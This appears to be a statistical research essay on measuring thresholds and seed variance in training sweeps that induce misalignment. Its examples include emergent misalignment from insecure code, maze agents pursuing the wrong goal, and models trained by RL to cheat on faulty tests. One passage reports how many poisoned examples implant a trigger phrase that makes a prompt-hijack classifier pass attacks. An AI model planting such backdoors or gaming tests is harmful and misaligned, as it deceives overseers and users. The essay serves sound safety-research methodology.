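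The fuller account, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), describes how Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (1, 2 or 3), the number of attention heads per layer (2 or 4) and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights (three values). They trained each of these 18 configurations with every combination of five seeds for the initial weights and three for the order of the data. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training.

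On the test strings, one group of models counted and another checked nesting. A third, small group relied only on the first symbol. That shortcut would have misclassified half of the negative examples in training, so these models evidently didn't use it there. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training.

The seed affected the outcome only in some configurations. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule. Two- and three-layer models could learn either rule, and the two-layer ones leaned more towards nesting. Weight decay made the outcomes more consistent, though it favoured counting in one- and three-layer models and nesting in two-layer ones. LSTMs, an older type of network, always learned the nesting rule. Changing depth or weight decay can therefore move a threshold and also change how much it varies between seeds, so a researcher cannot measure seed variance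 once for a task and reuse the result.

A score between two groups may come from a run whose accuracy is still fluctuating, rather than from a model halfway between two rules. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), which used the same question-forming task as Zhao and colleagues, tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps. Some runs settled on one rule. Others kept swinging between high and low accuracy on the test sentences, even though their training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences were stable. The final score of such a run depends on when training stops. Testing a few late checkpoints from each run is an easy way to recognize these cases.

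### Colour or shape

The clearest evidence that a seed alone can change an agent's goal comes from experiments in a maze. Langosco and colleagues had trained agents to reach a yellow line and then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In several runs with different seeds, the agents reliably chose the gem, apparently preferring colour to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the maze, which cut a training run from 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes. This let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. In the main experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed and tested each on the same 1,000 levels.

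With a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, as before. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, and most agents in both groups reached their goal efficiently. Retraining with a new seed could therefore turn a preference for colour into a preference for shape.

This seems to happen because the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and the green channel, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green channel prefer the green line and agents relying on the red channel prefer the gem. In a further set of 100 agents, trained on black backgrounds, the preference between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variance in the preference between a yellow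 gem and a red line. That is a substantial share, but something else must also have affected the agents' preferences.

The most important result for a threshold sweep is that the red-line test barely showed the disagreement between seeds. Seeds that agree on one test may still have learned different goals, so seed variance is worth measuring on more than one kind of test.

Even when agents split cleanly between two goals, the groups may not lie at 0 and 100%. An agent heading for one object accidentally steps on the other about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted 80% as a full preference. A perfect split would therefore produce peaks near 20% and 80%. The outcomes for agents trained on black backgrounds were partly split and partly gradual, because many of these agents had no strong preference between red and green lines.

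Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An ordinary sweep would have too few replicates to find such a rare case.

### Two seeds in emergent misalignment

Language models are harder to study this way because few researchers can fine-tune a large model 100 times. The table covers the five of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models that were significantly misaligned with one or both seeds. It gives the gap in alignment score (on a scale of 0 to 10) between the copies trained on secure and insecure code, and the last "safe" training step out of 40.

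| Model | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 | Last safe step, seed 100 | Last safe step, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | – | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | – | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | – | 32 |

Some models are classed as "misaligned with one seed only", but the data fit a gradual spread between seeds that a significance cutoff divides in two. Llama's gap with seed 100 had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The two seeds of DeepSeek-V3.1, which counts as consistent, differ by 1.36 points, more than those of any of the three inconsistent models. Two runs per model are too few to tell whether the spread is gradual or bimodal.

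The apparent threshold can also depend on how many seeds must show misalignment for a model to count as affected. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that consistent emergent misalignment needs more than 200 billion parameters, since the smallest model affected with both seeds has 235 billion. If one seed is enough, the smallest affected model has 30 billion, so the same runs give an apparent threshold almost eight times lower.

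The last safe checkpoint also varies between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it came at step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the coding task, and at step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%. A developer who chose to stop at step 24 based on the first run alone would have stopped too late in the second.

Some of that difference may be evaluation noise. Schreiber and Goldstein define the last safe checkpoint as the latest one whose alignment score is not significantly worse than the secure-code copy's. If one late checkpoint happens to score well, it counts as the last safe one even if earlier checkpoints were clearly misaligned. Taking the last checkpoint before the first significant gap would be more cautious, but a checkpoint that scored badly by chance could then make the onset look too early.

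### How far the onset can move

Other work found even larger differences in timing. The 2026 experiments on learning rates, in which further training removed an undesired behaviour, included ten repeat runs in several settings. The researchers measured how many steps the rate of the behaviour took to fall to 50%. Some settings varied much more than others, and they tentatively adopted error bars of a factor of four, slightly wider than the spread in the most variable setting. The repeats used the same training examples in a different order, so a full replication could well vary more.

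*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) describes models trained to learn rules based on parity (whether a count is odd or even). Near the limit of what the models could learn, GPT-style models began to follow the rule anywhere between about 2,000 and 20,000 steps, depending on the run. Of three models with another architecture, two learned the rule at around 100,000 steps, while the third never learned it reliably and increasingly memorized its training data instead. On an easier version of the task, the transitions were sharp and came at nearly the same time in every run.

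Instability was therefore greatest near the boundary between learnable and unlearnable tasks, where most runs in a threshold search are placed. Researchers who estimate seed variance from a few pilot runs far from the threshold will probably underestimate it. It is safer to estimate it by repeating a configuration whose outcome is uncertain.

A run that never makes the transition has no onset to average. Leaving it out makes the typical onset look too early, and recording the last step tested as its onset gives that run too early a value. It is better to report the share of runs that made the transition and the onsets of those that did.

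### Why more prompts don't help

Researchers often respond to noisy results by testing each model on more prompts. A short formula shows when this is worthwhile. Let p be the true share of bad answers from one run, and let σ be the standard deviation of p between seeds. If the researcher trains S seeds, scores m answers from each model and averages everything, the variance of that average is

σ²/S + E[p(1 − p)]/(Sm)

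where E stands for the average over seeds. The left-hand term comes from seed variance. The right-hand term is evaluation noise, because a single answer from a model that fails at rate p has variance p(1 − p), and there are Sm answers in total. Extra prompts shrink only the right-hand term.

Suppose σ is 0.2, or 20 percentage points, and the average rate is 50%. Then E[p(1 − p)] is 0.25 − 0.04, or 0.21. With three seeds and 720 answers per model, the number that Schreiber and Goldstein used, the terms are

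0.04/3 = 0.0133 and 0.21/2,160 = 0.0001

The seed term is over 100 times the term for sampling answers, so scoring ten times as many answers would leave the standard error of the average at 11.6 percentage points. Adding three seeds would reduce it to 8.2.

The formula treats all answers from a model as independent draws, which slightly understates the sampling error because each prompt supplies three of them. But even if each of the 240 prompts counted as only one draw, the seed term would still be about 46 times as large as the sampling term.

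The two terms are equal when m is E[p(1 − p)]/σ², which is about 5 in this example. This number can be much larger far from the threshold. If the average rate is 5% and σ is 2 points, it is about 118 answers, so a test with several hundred prompts makes sense.

The sharp and gradual cases are the two extremes of this formula. If half the runs fail completely and half don't fail at all, σ is 0.5 and the evaluation term is zero. One prompt per model would then be as good as 720, and three seeds would give a standard error of 29 points. If all runs have the same failure rate of 50%, σ is zero, and three seeds with 720 answers each would give a standard error of 1.1 points. A researcher who assumes the gradual case when the sharp one is true will therefore claim far too much precision.

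The variance between the measured scores slightly overstates σ², because those scores contain evaluation noise. Subtracting the average of p(1 − p)/m corrects for this. With only three seeds, the estimate of σ remains very rough.

### Which random choices to vary

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which isn't true if they share some of their random choices. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much variance each choice caused in five tasks by varying it 200 times with everything else fixed. Resampling the data caused the most. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the data.

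If the runs share some choices, their results have a correlation ρ, and the variance from seeds becomes

σ²/S + ((S − 1)/S)ρσ²

The second part doesn't go away as S grows. With σ at 0.2 and ρ at only 0.1, 30 seeds give a standard error of 7.2 points, compared with 3.7 if the seeds were independent, and adding more seeds can't bring it below 6.3. Bouthillier and colleagues saw this effect in practice. Even in the task where varying only the initial weights worked best, 100 such runs estimated the average no better than two fully independent runs would have. Varying everything except the choice of hyperparameters did much better for the same compute. They recommend randomizing as many sources of variation as possible.

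That work measured ordinary accuracy on benchmarks, but newer results on unusual inputs are similar. Seeds can produce different results even though fine-tuning usually starts from fixed pretrained weights. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), only the order of the examples was random, yet in the two configurations that generalized best, one or two of the five seeds did much worse than the others on all three sets of unfamiliar images.

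The pretrained model is also partly a product of chance. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open language model, on the same insecure code. Fine-tuning made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly during pretraining. The results are averaged over four seeds, so differences between fine-tuning seeds are unlikely to explain these changes. Neighbouring checkpoints also differed greatly on other tests. On one arithmetic test with a misleading pattern in the examples, accuracy went from 81% to 0% and back to 82% within 40 billion tokens, in a run of several trillion.

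Almost every sweep holds the base checkpoint fixed, so the threshold it finds may be wrong for a checkpoint saved slightly earlier or later. Few developers publish intermediate checkpoints, but where they exist, repeating the runs nearest the threshold from two or three of them would show how much the threshold varies between them. Someone who only wants to know how much harmful data one released model tolerates can ignore this source of variation.

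Each replicate in a fine-tuning sweep should have a new data order, new initial weights for any added layers, and a fresh sample of good and bad examples from a larger pool. In reinforcement learning, the training levels should vary too. The prompts, the judge and the cutoff should stay the same, since changing them changes what counts as failure.

Using one seed for every random choice is convenient, but it makes it hard to tell which choice caused a difference between runs. In the colour-and-shape mazes, the seed fixed both the initial weights and the training levels, so we can't tell from the results which of them determined an agent's preference. Li and colleagues used a crossed design with separate seeds for weights and data order, which can separate such effects.

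Researchers also have to decide whether to reuse seeds from one value of x to the next. Suppose the sharp case holds in the invented example, and someone trains three runs at each of 19 values from 5% to 95% harmful data. Using the same three seeds throughout shows where each seed's threshold lies, which makes it the better choice for learning why the average curve has its shape, but the average of the three thresholds has a standard error of about 5 points. If the goal is to find where the average curve crosses 50%, it is better to use new seeds for all 57 runs, which locates the average threshold to within about 3 points but doesn't show any individual seed's threshold.

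Many studies still have no replicates. Brown and Young trained 298 maze agents with one seed each. They list this as a limitation and argue that symmetries among their many training sequences serve a similar purpose to replicates. Their argument is reasonable for general patterns across agents, but a surprising result in any single agent could be due to its seed.

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) sets a better standard. Every configuration has three seeds, a claim needs the predicted behaviour in at least two of them, and the results always include each seed's outcome. Nobody may add seeds after seeing a verdict. This rule matters most near a threshold. If a configuration fails half the time, there is a 50% chance that a majority of three seeds will fail. A researcher who hopes to report a failure, and trains two more seeds whenever fewer than two of the first three fail, raises the chance of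 a majority failing to 59%. The study also trained models on three further seeds reserved for replication, but did not test those models.

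## How sure one can be of a threshold

A threshold reported as "between 30 and 50% harmful data" may be only a bracket, meaning that the runs at 30% passed and the runs at 50% failed. A stronger report gives an interval with a stated *coverage*. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true threshold in 95% of repeated sweeps. Both rest on the assumption that the response curve crosses the 50% response level exactly once, which needs its own evidence.

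### Bounds from a few seeds

If the true failure rate at some value is p, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves this chance at 5% or more is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all passing | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A researcher needs five passing runs without a failure to be 95% sure that a value is on the passing side of a 50% threshold, so three are not enough. To be 95% sure of both ends of a bracket at once, the researcher needs six passes in a row at one end and six failures in a row at the other.

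Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three seeds per value in the Cheese on a Dish maze. Even if all three agents trained with 1% distinguishing levels learned the intended goal, the failure rate there could exceed 50%, so the threshold could be above 1%. Cheese in the Corner had eight seeds, which is enough to place a value on the passing side of the threshold if all eight succeed. A single failure in eight runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 31% to 47%. A developer who can tolerate only 10% failures would need 29 runs without a failure.

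Runs at neighbouring values help a little if the failure rate can only rise with the share of harmful data. Suppose three runs pass at each of 10, 20 and 30% harmful data. The failure rate at 10% can't be higher than at the other two values, so all nine runs count towards its upper limit, which drops to 28%. But the limit at 30%, the end of the bracket that matters, is still 63%.

### Fitting a curve

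A fitted curve uses all the runs at once. For language models, where each run has a share of bad answers, the logistic curve needs an extra term for the seed. If p_i is the true share of bad answers from run i, trained at x_i, then

ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)) = (x_i − θ)/s + u_i

Here u_i is a random shift for that run's seed, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Each seed's curve crosses 50% at θ − s·u_i, so the per-seed thresholds have a standard deviation of sτ. A fit without u_i would treat hundreds of answers from one model as independent evidence about θ, and the interval would be far too narrow when most of the variance comes from seeds. If each run only passes or fails and each seed appears once, one can't separate u_i from the steepness of the curve and has to use the ordinary logistic fit.

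*Profile likelihood* turns the fit into an interval. The likelihood is the probability of the observed outcomes for given values of θ and s. The method works like this:

1. Pick a candidate value of θ.
2. Find the s that makes the likelihood as high as possible for that θ.
3. Repeat for every candidate.
4. Keep the candidates whose log likelihood is within 1.92 of the best.

In an invented example, four runs at each of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% harmful data produce 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 failures respectively. The best fit has θ at 40% and s at 6.3, and the 95% interval for θ runs from 31 to 49%. That interval is 18 percentage points wide, even though the twenty runs are well placed and failures rise steadily with the share of harmful data.

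The Bayesian alternative is to multiply the likelihood by a prior for θ and s, and report the middle 95% of the resulting *posterior* distribution for θ. Software for the Psi method already keeps this distribution during the search, so the interval takes no further work.

### Resampling runs

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new data set from the original, with replacement, and refitting the curve to each one. If the researcher draws whole training runs, each with all its answers, the results show how much the threshold might move if somebody trained the models again. Drawing single answers instead captures only the variation from having the same models answer again.

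In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B by reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, so that it learned to cheat. Some of the models had first trained on synthetic documents that described such cheating as acceptable. For the main results, they calculated error bars from evaluation samples pooled across runs, and they warn that this can underestimate the variation between runs. In an appendix they therefore reduce each run to one score. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

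The two groups don't overlap, and a permutation test gives p = 0.008. The test counts how many of the 126 ways to split the nine scores into groups of four and five produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, so 1/126, or 0.008, is the smallest p-value this experiment could have produced. With three runs in each group, there are only 20 ways to split the scores and the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.1, so three passes at one end of a bracket and three failures at the other cannot reach significance at the usual 5% level.

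The run bootstrap is also unreliable with three seeds. If all three runs pass, every resample passes too, so the bootstrap gives a failure rate of 0% with no uncertainty, even though the exact upper limit is 63%. Even when the runs differ, resampling only three of them makes the standard error about 18% too small on average.

The choice of test items adds further uncertainty. Domingues and colleagues computed their intervals from 300 resamples of the test items, so the intervals account for this choice but not for variation from retraining. Zhang and colleagues compared runs with different learning schedules and looked for pairs in which one run had both the lower training loss and the better alignment score. The largest gap in alignment score within such a pair was 10 to 19 points (out of 100) with 24 questions and 1.5 to 4 points with 200 or 320. They had already sampled 50 or 100 answers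 to every question, and more answers to the same 24 questions would not have removed the gap.

### A dose grid with clustered intervals

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives an unusually well documented dose-response curve for adding a misalignment-related direction to the activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A dose of 0.3 shifts the model's activity by 30% of its typical size.

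| Dose | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% |

A straight line through these points has a slope of 2.21, or 22 percentage points per 0.1 of dose, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 3.98. The interval is very wide despite the 700 answers per dose because the bootstrap resampled *clusters* of answers, and there were only 83 clusters.

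Each cluster is one evaluation prompt with all its answers. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so the prompt is the right unit to resample when testing whether the slope would hold on other questions. The interval doesn't cover a different or retrained model, because the experiment used a single model with no fine-tuning and had no seeds to resample. Another experiment in the same work compared separately trained models, and its intervals include an extra term for seed variance, which resampling prompts doesn't capture.

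The clusters also affect the curve itself because they differ in size. Eight standard questions had 50 answers each, and 75 others had four each, so the eight standard questions get 10% of the weight when averaging over prompts and 57% when averaging over answers. Averaging over answers, and including those close to the subject of the bad advice, raises the rate at the highest dose from 45.4% to 58.3%. This puts a 50% threshold between 0.25 and 0.30, while averaging over prompts without those answers gives no 50% crossing in this range. A 10% threshold lies between 0.20 and 0.25 when each prompt counts equally.

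A bootstrap interval can also exclude zero for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence. For this reason, the same work does not report a slope for how misalignment grows with the number of subjects in the training data. It had three results for two subjects and only one for four. About a third of the resamples left out the four-subject result, so no slope could be computed from them. Every other resample gave a positive slope, so the interval would have excluded zero on the basis of that one result. A sweep with a single failing run at the top of its range has the same problem.

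### Perfectly separated runs

Suppose three runs pass at 30% harmful data and three fail at 50%. With θ at 40%, a logistic curve gives these six outcomes a combined probability of 47% if s is 5, 96% if s is 2, and 99.97% if s is 1. The probability keeps rising as s shrinks, so the best slope is infinite and the curve becomes a step, which fits equally well anywhere between 30% and 50%. Statisticians call this *separation*. Software either reports an error or returns a very large slope with an even larger standard error.

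Profile likelihood still gives an interval here, the bracket itself (30 to 50%). But the cutoff of 1.92 is an approximation for large samples. If the threshold were exactly 50%, three runs at 50% would all fail one time in eight, so confidence in the interval should be below 95%.

A prior for s repairs the fit because it makes extremely steep curves no more credible than the researcher thinks they are. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and try several priors for s:

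| Prior for s | 95% interval for θ |
|---|---|
| Certainly 1 | 31 to 49% |
| 1, 5 or 15, equally likely | 28 to 52% |
| Certainly 15 | 13 to 67% |

With the mixed prior, the six runs raise the probability that s is 1 from a third to 63%, and leave a 10% probability that s is 15. Six separated runs provide little information about s, so the interval's assumptions about s come mostly from the prior. It is better to report the interval under two or three priors, or to take s from an earlier sweep on a similar task. The penalty on large coefficients used in two-setting regressions is also a prior, so its strength should be checked in the same way.

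### Sharp or merely steep

Six separated runs are also poor evidence that a transition is sharp. Profile likelihood gives a range for s from 0 to about 10 percentage points. At s = 10, the failure rate rises from 10% to 90% as the share of harmful data increases by about 45 points.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studies *backdoors*, hidden trigger phrases that change a model's behaviour. Lelle fine-tuned a small Qwen model to recognize prompts that try to hijack an AI system. The training set had 546 clean examples plus a few poisoned ones, which taught the model to pass any hijacking prompt that began with a certain phrase. In a coarse sweep with one seed, the attack succeeded on 1.7% of test prompts after 10 poisoned examples and on 100% after 25. Such a sweep could not distinguish a jump from a smooth rise with large differences between seeds, so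 Lelle trained three seeds at every count from 15 to 24.

| Poisoned examples | Mean success | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31% | 9 points |
| 17 | 39% | 8 points |
| 19 | 56% | 6 points |
| 20 | 73% | 17 points |
| 22 | 69% | 22 points |
| 24 | 94% | 6 points |

Success rises gradually with the number of poisoned examples. A logistic curve fitted to all ten means has its threshold near 18 examples and a scale parameter s of about 2.5, so success climbs from 10% to 90% over roughly 11 examples. Individual runs are gradual too, because the standard deviation at 15 examples is lower than the roughly 46 points expected if every run were all-or-nothing.

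Lelle attributes the larger spread between 18 and 22 examples in the finer sweep to which prompts were poisoned, but the same seed also set the initial weights and the data order, so any of the three could be responsible. Lelle also gives 15 as the count at which the attack becomes statistically detectable. But 15 is the lowest count in the finer sweep, and nothing was tested between 10 and 15, so the onset can only be placed somewhere in that range.

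To test for sharpness, a researcher has to say beforehand how narrow a transition must be to count as sharp, for example an s below 2. The transition is sharp if the whole interval for s lies below that limit and gradual if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Most coarse sweeps will be inconclusive, because a step and a moderately steep curve predict nearly the same outcomes except inside the transition, so replicates have to go there. With pass-or-fail outcomes, five runs at the threshold of a smooth curve will give a mixture of passes and failures 94% of the time, whereas a step gives a mixture only if the tested value falls exactly on it.

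Even a narrow interval for s doesn't establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a steep curve is a phase transition only if it becomes sharper in some limit, such as larger models or more data. Testing that means repeating the sweep at several sizes and checking whether s shrinks. One model is also not enough to generalize from. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) describes sweeps over the strength parameter of DPO, a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. Of three models with about 7 billion parameters, Mistral's capabilities changed abruptly, Qwen's changed smoothly, and Llama 2's changed selectively.

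### Whether there is a threshold

Before locating a threshold, a researcher should check that at least one tested value produces real misalignment. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) requires the change from the original model to be statistically significant across questions and larger than the change produced by fine-tuning the same model on harmless data. With enough questions, almost any fine-tuning causes a statistically significant change, so the second requirement is mainly what distinguishes misalignment from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning.

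The failure rate may also reverse direction as the parameter increases. The main finding of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) is that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen its effect. An ordinary logistic fit would then give a narrow but meaningless interval for θ, because it assumes the rate moves in only one direction. The simplest way to catch this is to plot the raw results at every value tested.

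If the failing region is defined loosely, its boundary can also depend on the number of seeds. *The Viscosity of Logic* reports a narrow band of settings in which a measure of logical ability is positive in at least one run, and notes that other seeds may give the opposite sign. Adding seeds can widen a band defined this way but never narrow it. Requiring a fixed share of runs, such as half, to be positive gives a boundary that stabilizes as seeds are added.

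To conclude instead that the range contains no threshold, one needs an interval that lies wholly within a band of effects too small to matter. A non-significant result isn't enough. In the persona-subspace work, one attempt to edit misalignment out of a model's weights seemed to meet this standard, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.14 standard deviations and a band of 0.4 either side of zero. But that analysis treated 195 test items as independent when they came from only 75 prompts. With the prompt as the unit of analysis, the interval extended outside the band, so the result was only a failure to find an effect, with no bound on its size.

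### After an adaptive search

Choosing runs adaptively doesn't invalidate a likelihood-based estimate. The rule for choosing the next value uses only results the researcher already has, so it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't depend on θ or s, and that factor cancels. The researcher can therefore fit a logistic curve or compute a posterior exactly as if the values had been fixed in advance.

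Averaging failure rates across searches can give a biased estimate when earlier results determine how many runs a value gets. Suppose the failure rate at some value is 50%, and the search leaves that value after a failure but repeats it once after a pass. Half the time the search records one failure in one run (100%), a quarter of the time one in two (50%), and a quarter of the time none in two (0%). These rates average 62.5%. Across many searches, total failures divided by total runs is still 50%, so methods that use counts do better than methods that average rates. The share of failures over a whole staircase is even less informative, since the procedure pushes it towards 50% whatever the threshold is.

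Repeated significance tests can also produce false results. Suppose a researcher keeps adding seeds at one value, runs a one-sided test at the 5% level after each, and stops as soon as the failure rate is significantly above 50%. If the value is exactly at the threshold, the chance of a false result within 20 runs is about 10%. If the researcher would also stop for a rate significantly below 50%, the chance is about 20%. Testing only twice, after 10 and 20 runs, at the 2.5% level each time keeps the chance of a false result in each direction within 5%. Alternatively, the researcher can let the search finish, train new seeds at the two ends of its bracket, and apply the exact bounds to those runs alone.

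Confidence in a threshold depends on the fitted model being right, and an adaptive search collects little evidence about whether it is. Its runs cluster around the threshold, where a curve that levels off at 70% may look much like one that reaches 100%. Searches over several settings have the same problem. Ishibashi and colleagues prove a lower bound on F1, a measure of classification accuracy, when their search stops. If it labels 40 configurations as above the level and 10 as too close to call, F1 is at least 80/90, or 0.89, with the stated confidence. That confidence is calculated from a fitted Gaussian process, so it may be far too high if the process is too smooth for the real boundary.

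### Rereading a published threshold

Ouyang and colleagues reported a clear threshold at 50% correct data for GPT-4o. Their five mixtures contained 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90% incorrect answers about finance, health, law or code. They tested obvious errors in all four subjects and subtle errors in all but code. Their accounts of what 10 to 25% incorrect data does are contradictory. In the abstract, they write that it dramatically degrades performance in the subject but does not affect moral alignment. In the results section, they describe both effects as insignificant. In the discussion, they report a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned outputs, and in the conclusion they describe a dramatic drop in performance and safety at just 10% incorrect data.

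The appendix tables support the results section. For code, the share of poor or dangerous answers was 3% with 10% incorrect data and 5% with 25%, against 4% for the original model. For alignment, the table below gives the share of harmful answers to questions outside the training subject.

| Training data | Up to 50% incorrect | 75% incorrect | 90% incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, obvious errors | 0% | 9.5% | 22.5% |
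| Finance, subtle errors | 0% | 5.0% | 38.9% |
| Law, obvious errors | 0% | 2.3% | 29.7% |
| Law, subtle errors | 0% | 0% | 46.5% |
| Code, obvious errors | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Health is missing because the paper's health table repeats the finance rows, including the labels, so health can't be compared with the 25% at which Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment from health advice.

In three of the four finance and law series, harmful answers first appear somewhere between 50 and 75% incorrect data. In the fourth, which uses subtle legal errors, they first appear between 75 and 90%. The reported threshold of 50% is the highest share of incorrect data that produced no harmful answers, so the onset could be just above 50% or close to 75%. In all four series, the rate of harmful answers reaches 10% somewhere between 75 and 90% incorrect data. No series reaches 50% harmful answers, and code shows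 no threshold.

Some runs at the 50% end could still go wrong. The tables give no results for individual seeds, but if the zeros average all three seeds, then three runs per series produced no harmful answers. With only three clean runs, the failure rate in any one series could be as high as 63%. Pooling the four finance and law series gives twelve clean runs and lowers that limit to 22%, but this assumes that all four share the same failure rate, which their results at 75% and 90% give some reason to doubt.

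## Dividing a fixed budget of runs

How well a sweep locates a threshold depends on both the number of runs and where they are placed. The designs can be compared on a hypothetical problem in which a researcher has 48 runs to find what share x of a maze agent's training levels must be distinguishing. The share can be anywhere from 10^−5 to 10^−1 (0.001% to 10%), and the researcher scores each run only as failed or not. The true threshold, unknown to the researcher, is 0.005, or 0.5%.

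Failure becomes rarer as x rises. With u for the base-10 logarithm of x and θ for the logarithm of the threshold, the response curve is

p = 1/(1 + exp((u − θ)/s))

One unit of u is a factor of ten, so the range is 4 units long. All errors and bracket widths in this comparison are in units of u. An error of 0.1 is a factor of 1.26, and an error of 0.3 is a factor of 2.

In the gradual version of the problem, s is 0.2, and the failure rate falls from 90% to 10% as the distinguishing level rises from 0.18% to 1.4%. In the sharp version, s is 0.02, and the same fall occurs between 0.45% and 0.55%.

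### The standard error of the threshold

Let y be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it passes. The log likelihood of that outcome is

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

When θ moves, p changes at the rate p(1 − p)/s, and the log likelihood therefore changes at the rate (y − p)/s. The variance of this rate is the run's *Fisher information*, a standard measure of how much one observation reveals about a parameter. Since y has variance p(1 − p), the information is p(1 − p)/s². The information from independent runs adds up, and the standard error is roughly one over the square root of the total:

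SE = s/√(Σp(1 − p))

*Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) weights each observation in a logistic model by p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. A run at the threshold adds 0.25 to the sum of the weights, a run where the failure rate is 10% or 90% adds 0.09, and a run where it is 1% or 99% adds only about 0.01. The formula treats s as known, but it also holds when s is estimated from runs placed symmetrically around the threshold.

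### The gradual curve

An even logarithmic grid puts the 48 runs 0.085 apart. The sum is 2.35, so the standard error is 0.2/√2.35, or 0.13. A 95% interval would typically extend from about 0.28% to 0.90%. The 48 runs provide only as much information as nine or ten runs at the threshold, because most of them have predictable outcomes.

Log-uniform draws also give an average error of about 0.13, though roughly one set in eight has an error above 0.15. Uniform draws give 0.16. The loss is small because the threshold is fairly high in the range. If the threshold were at 0.1%, the error with uniform draws would be about 0.35, and even that understates the error, because there would be a 62% chance that none of the 48 runs landed below the threshold.

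A two-stage design does much better. Sixteen runs on a coarse logarithmic grid locate the threshold with an error of 0.23, and the researcher puts the other 32 runs near that estimate. The final error is about 0.07, which an even grid would need about 150 runs to match. Even if the coarse estimate is off by its full standard error, the final error is only 0.08. The best possible error is 0.06, but achieving it would require putting all 48 runs exactly at the threshold, which the researcher doesn't know in advance.

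### The sharp curve

The formula fails on the sharp curve. It gives 0.04 for the even grid, but it is an approximation for sweeps with many uncertain outcomes, and only about one of the 48 values falls where the failure rate is between 10% and 90%. The researcher sees a block of failures and then a block of passes, and the gap between the last failure and the first pass limits precision.

| Design | Standard error, gradual curve | Bracket, sharp curve |
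|---|---|---|
| Even logarithmic grid | 0.13 | 0.085 |
| Log-uniform draws | 0.13 on average | 0.16 on average |
| Uniform draws | 0.16 | 0.35 on average |
| 16 coarse runs, 32 near the estimate | 0.07 | Narrower than the transition |
| Bisection, six correct steps | – | 0.06 |
| All 48 runs at the threshold | 0.06 | – |

(The figure of 0.35 leaves out the 9% of cases in which no uniform draw lands below the threshold.)

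Six runs of bisection beat 48 runs on a grid. The first three are almost certain to pick the correct half of the bracket, and the next two do so 93% and 98% of the time. The last run is so close to the threshold that it is right only 64% of the time, so a few extra seeds are useful there but would be wasted on earlier runs. The runs don't have to be exactly at the midpoint. For a noise-free curve, Kearns and colleagues show that a run a fraction z of the way into the bracket leaves, on average, z² + (1 − z)² of the bracket. At z = 0.4 that is 52%, compared with 50% at the midpoint, so rounding to convenient values makes little difference.

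When the transition is sharp, choosing each run based on the previous result improves the estimate, and replicates far from the threshold add almost nothing. When the transition is gradual, bisection would get all six steps right only one time in ten. The estimate then depends mainly on the number of runs near the threshold, and past a certain point only a larger budget improves it.

The researcher doesn't know whether the curve is sharp or gradual, and the coarse stage is a poor way to find out. On the sharp curve, 16 single runs almost always show only failures up to some value and only passes above it, but on the gradual curve they also do so about two times in three.

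### Replicates or new configurations

After the coarse stage, the researcher could train more seeds at the same few values or keep trying new ones. If the logistic model is right, the choice hardly matters. On the gradual curve, for example, a run at 0.55% distinguishing levels gives about 1% less information than another seed at 0.5%.

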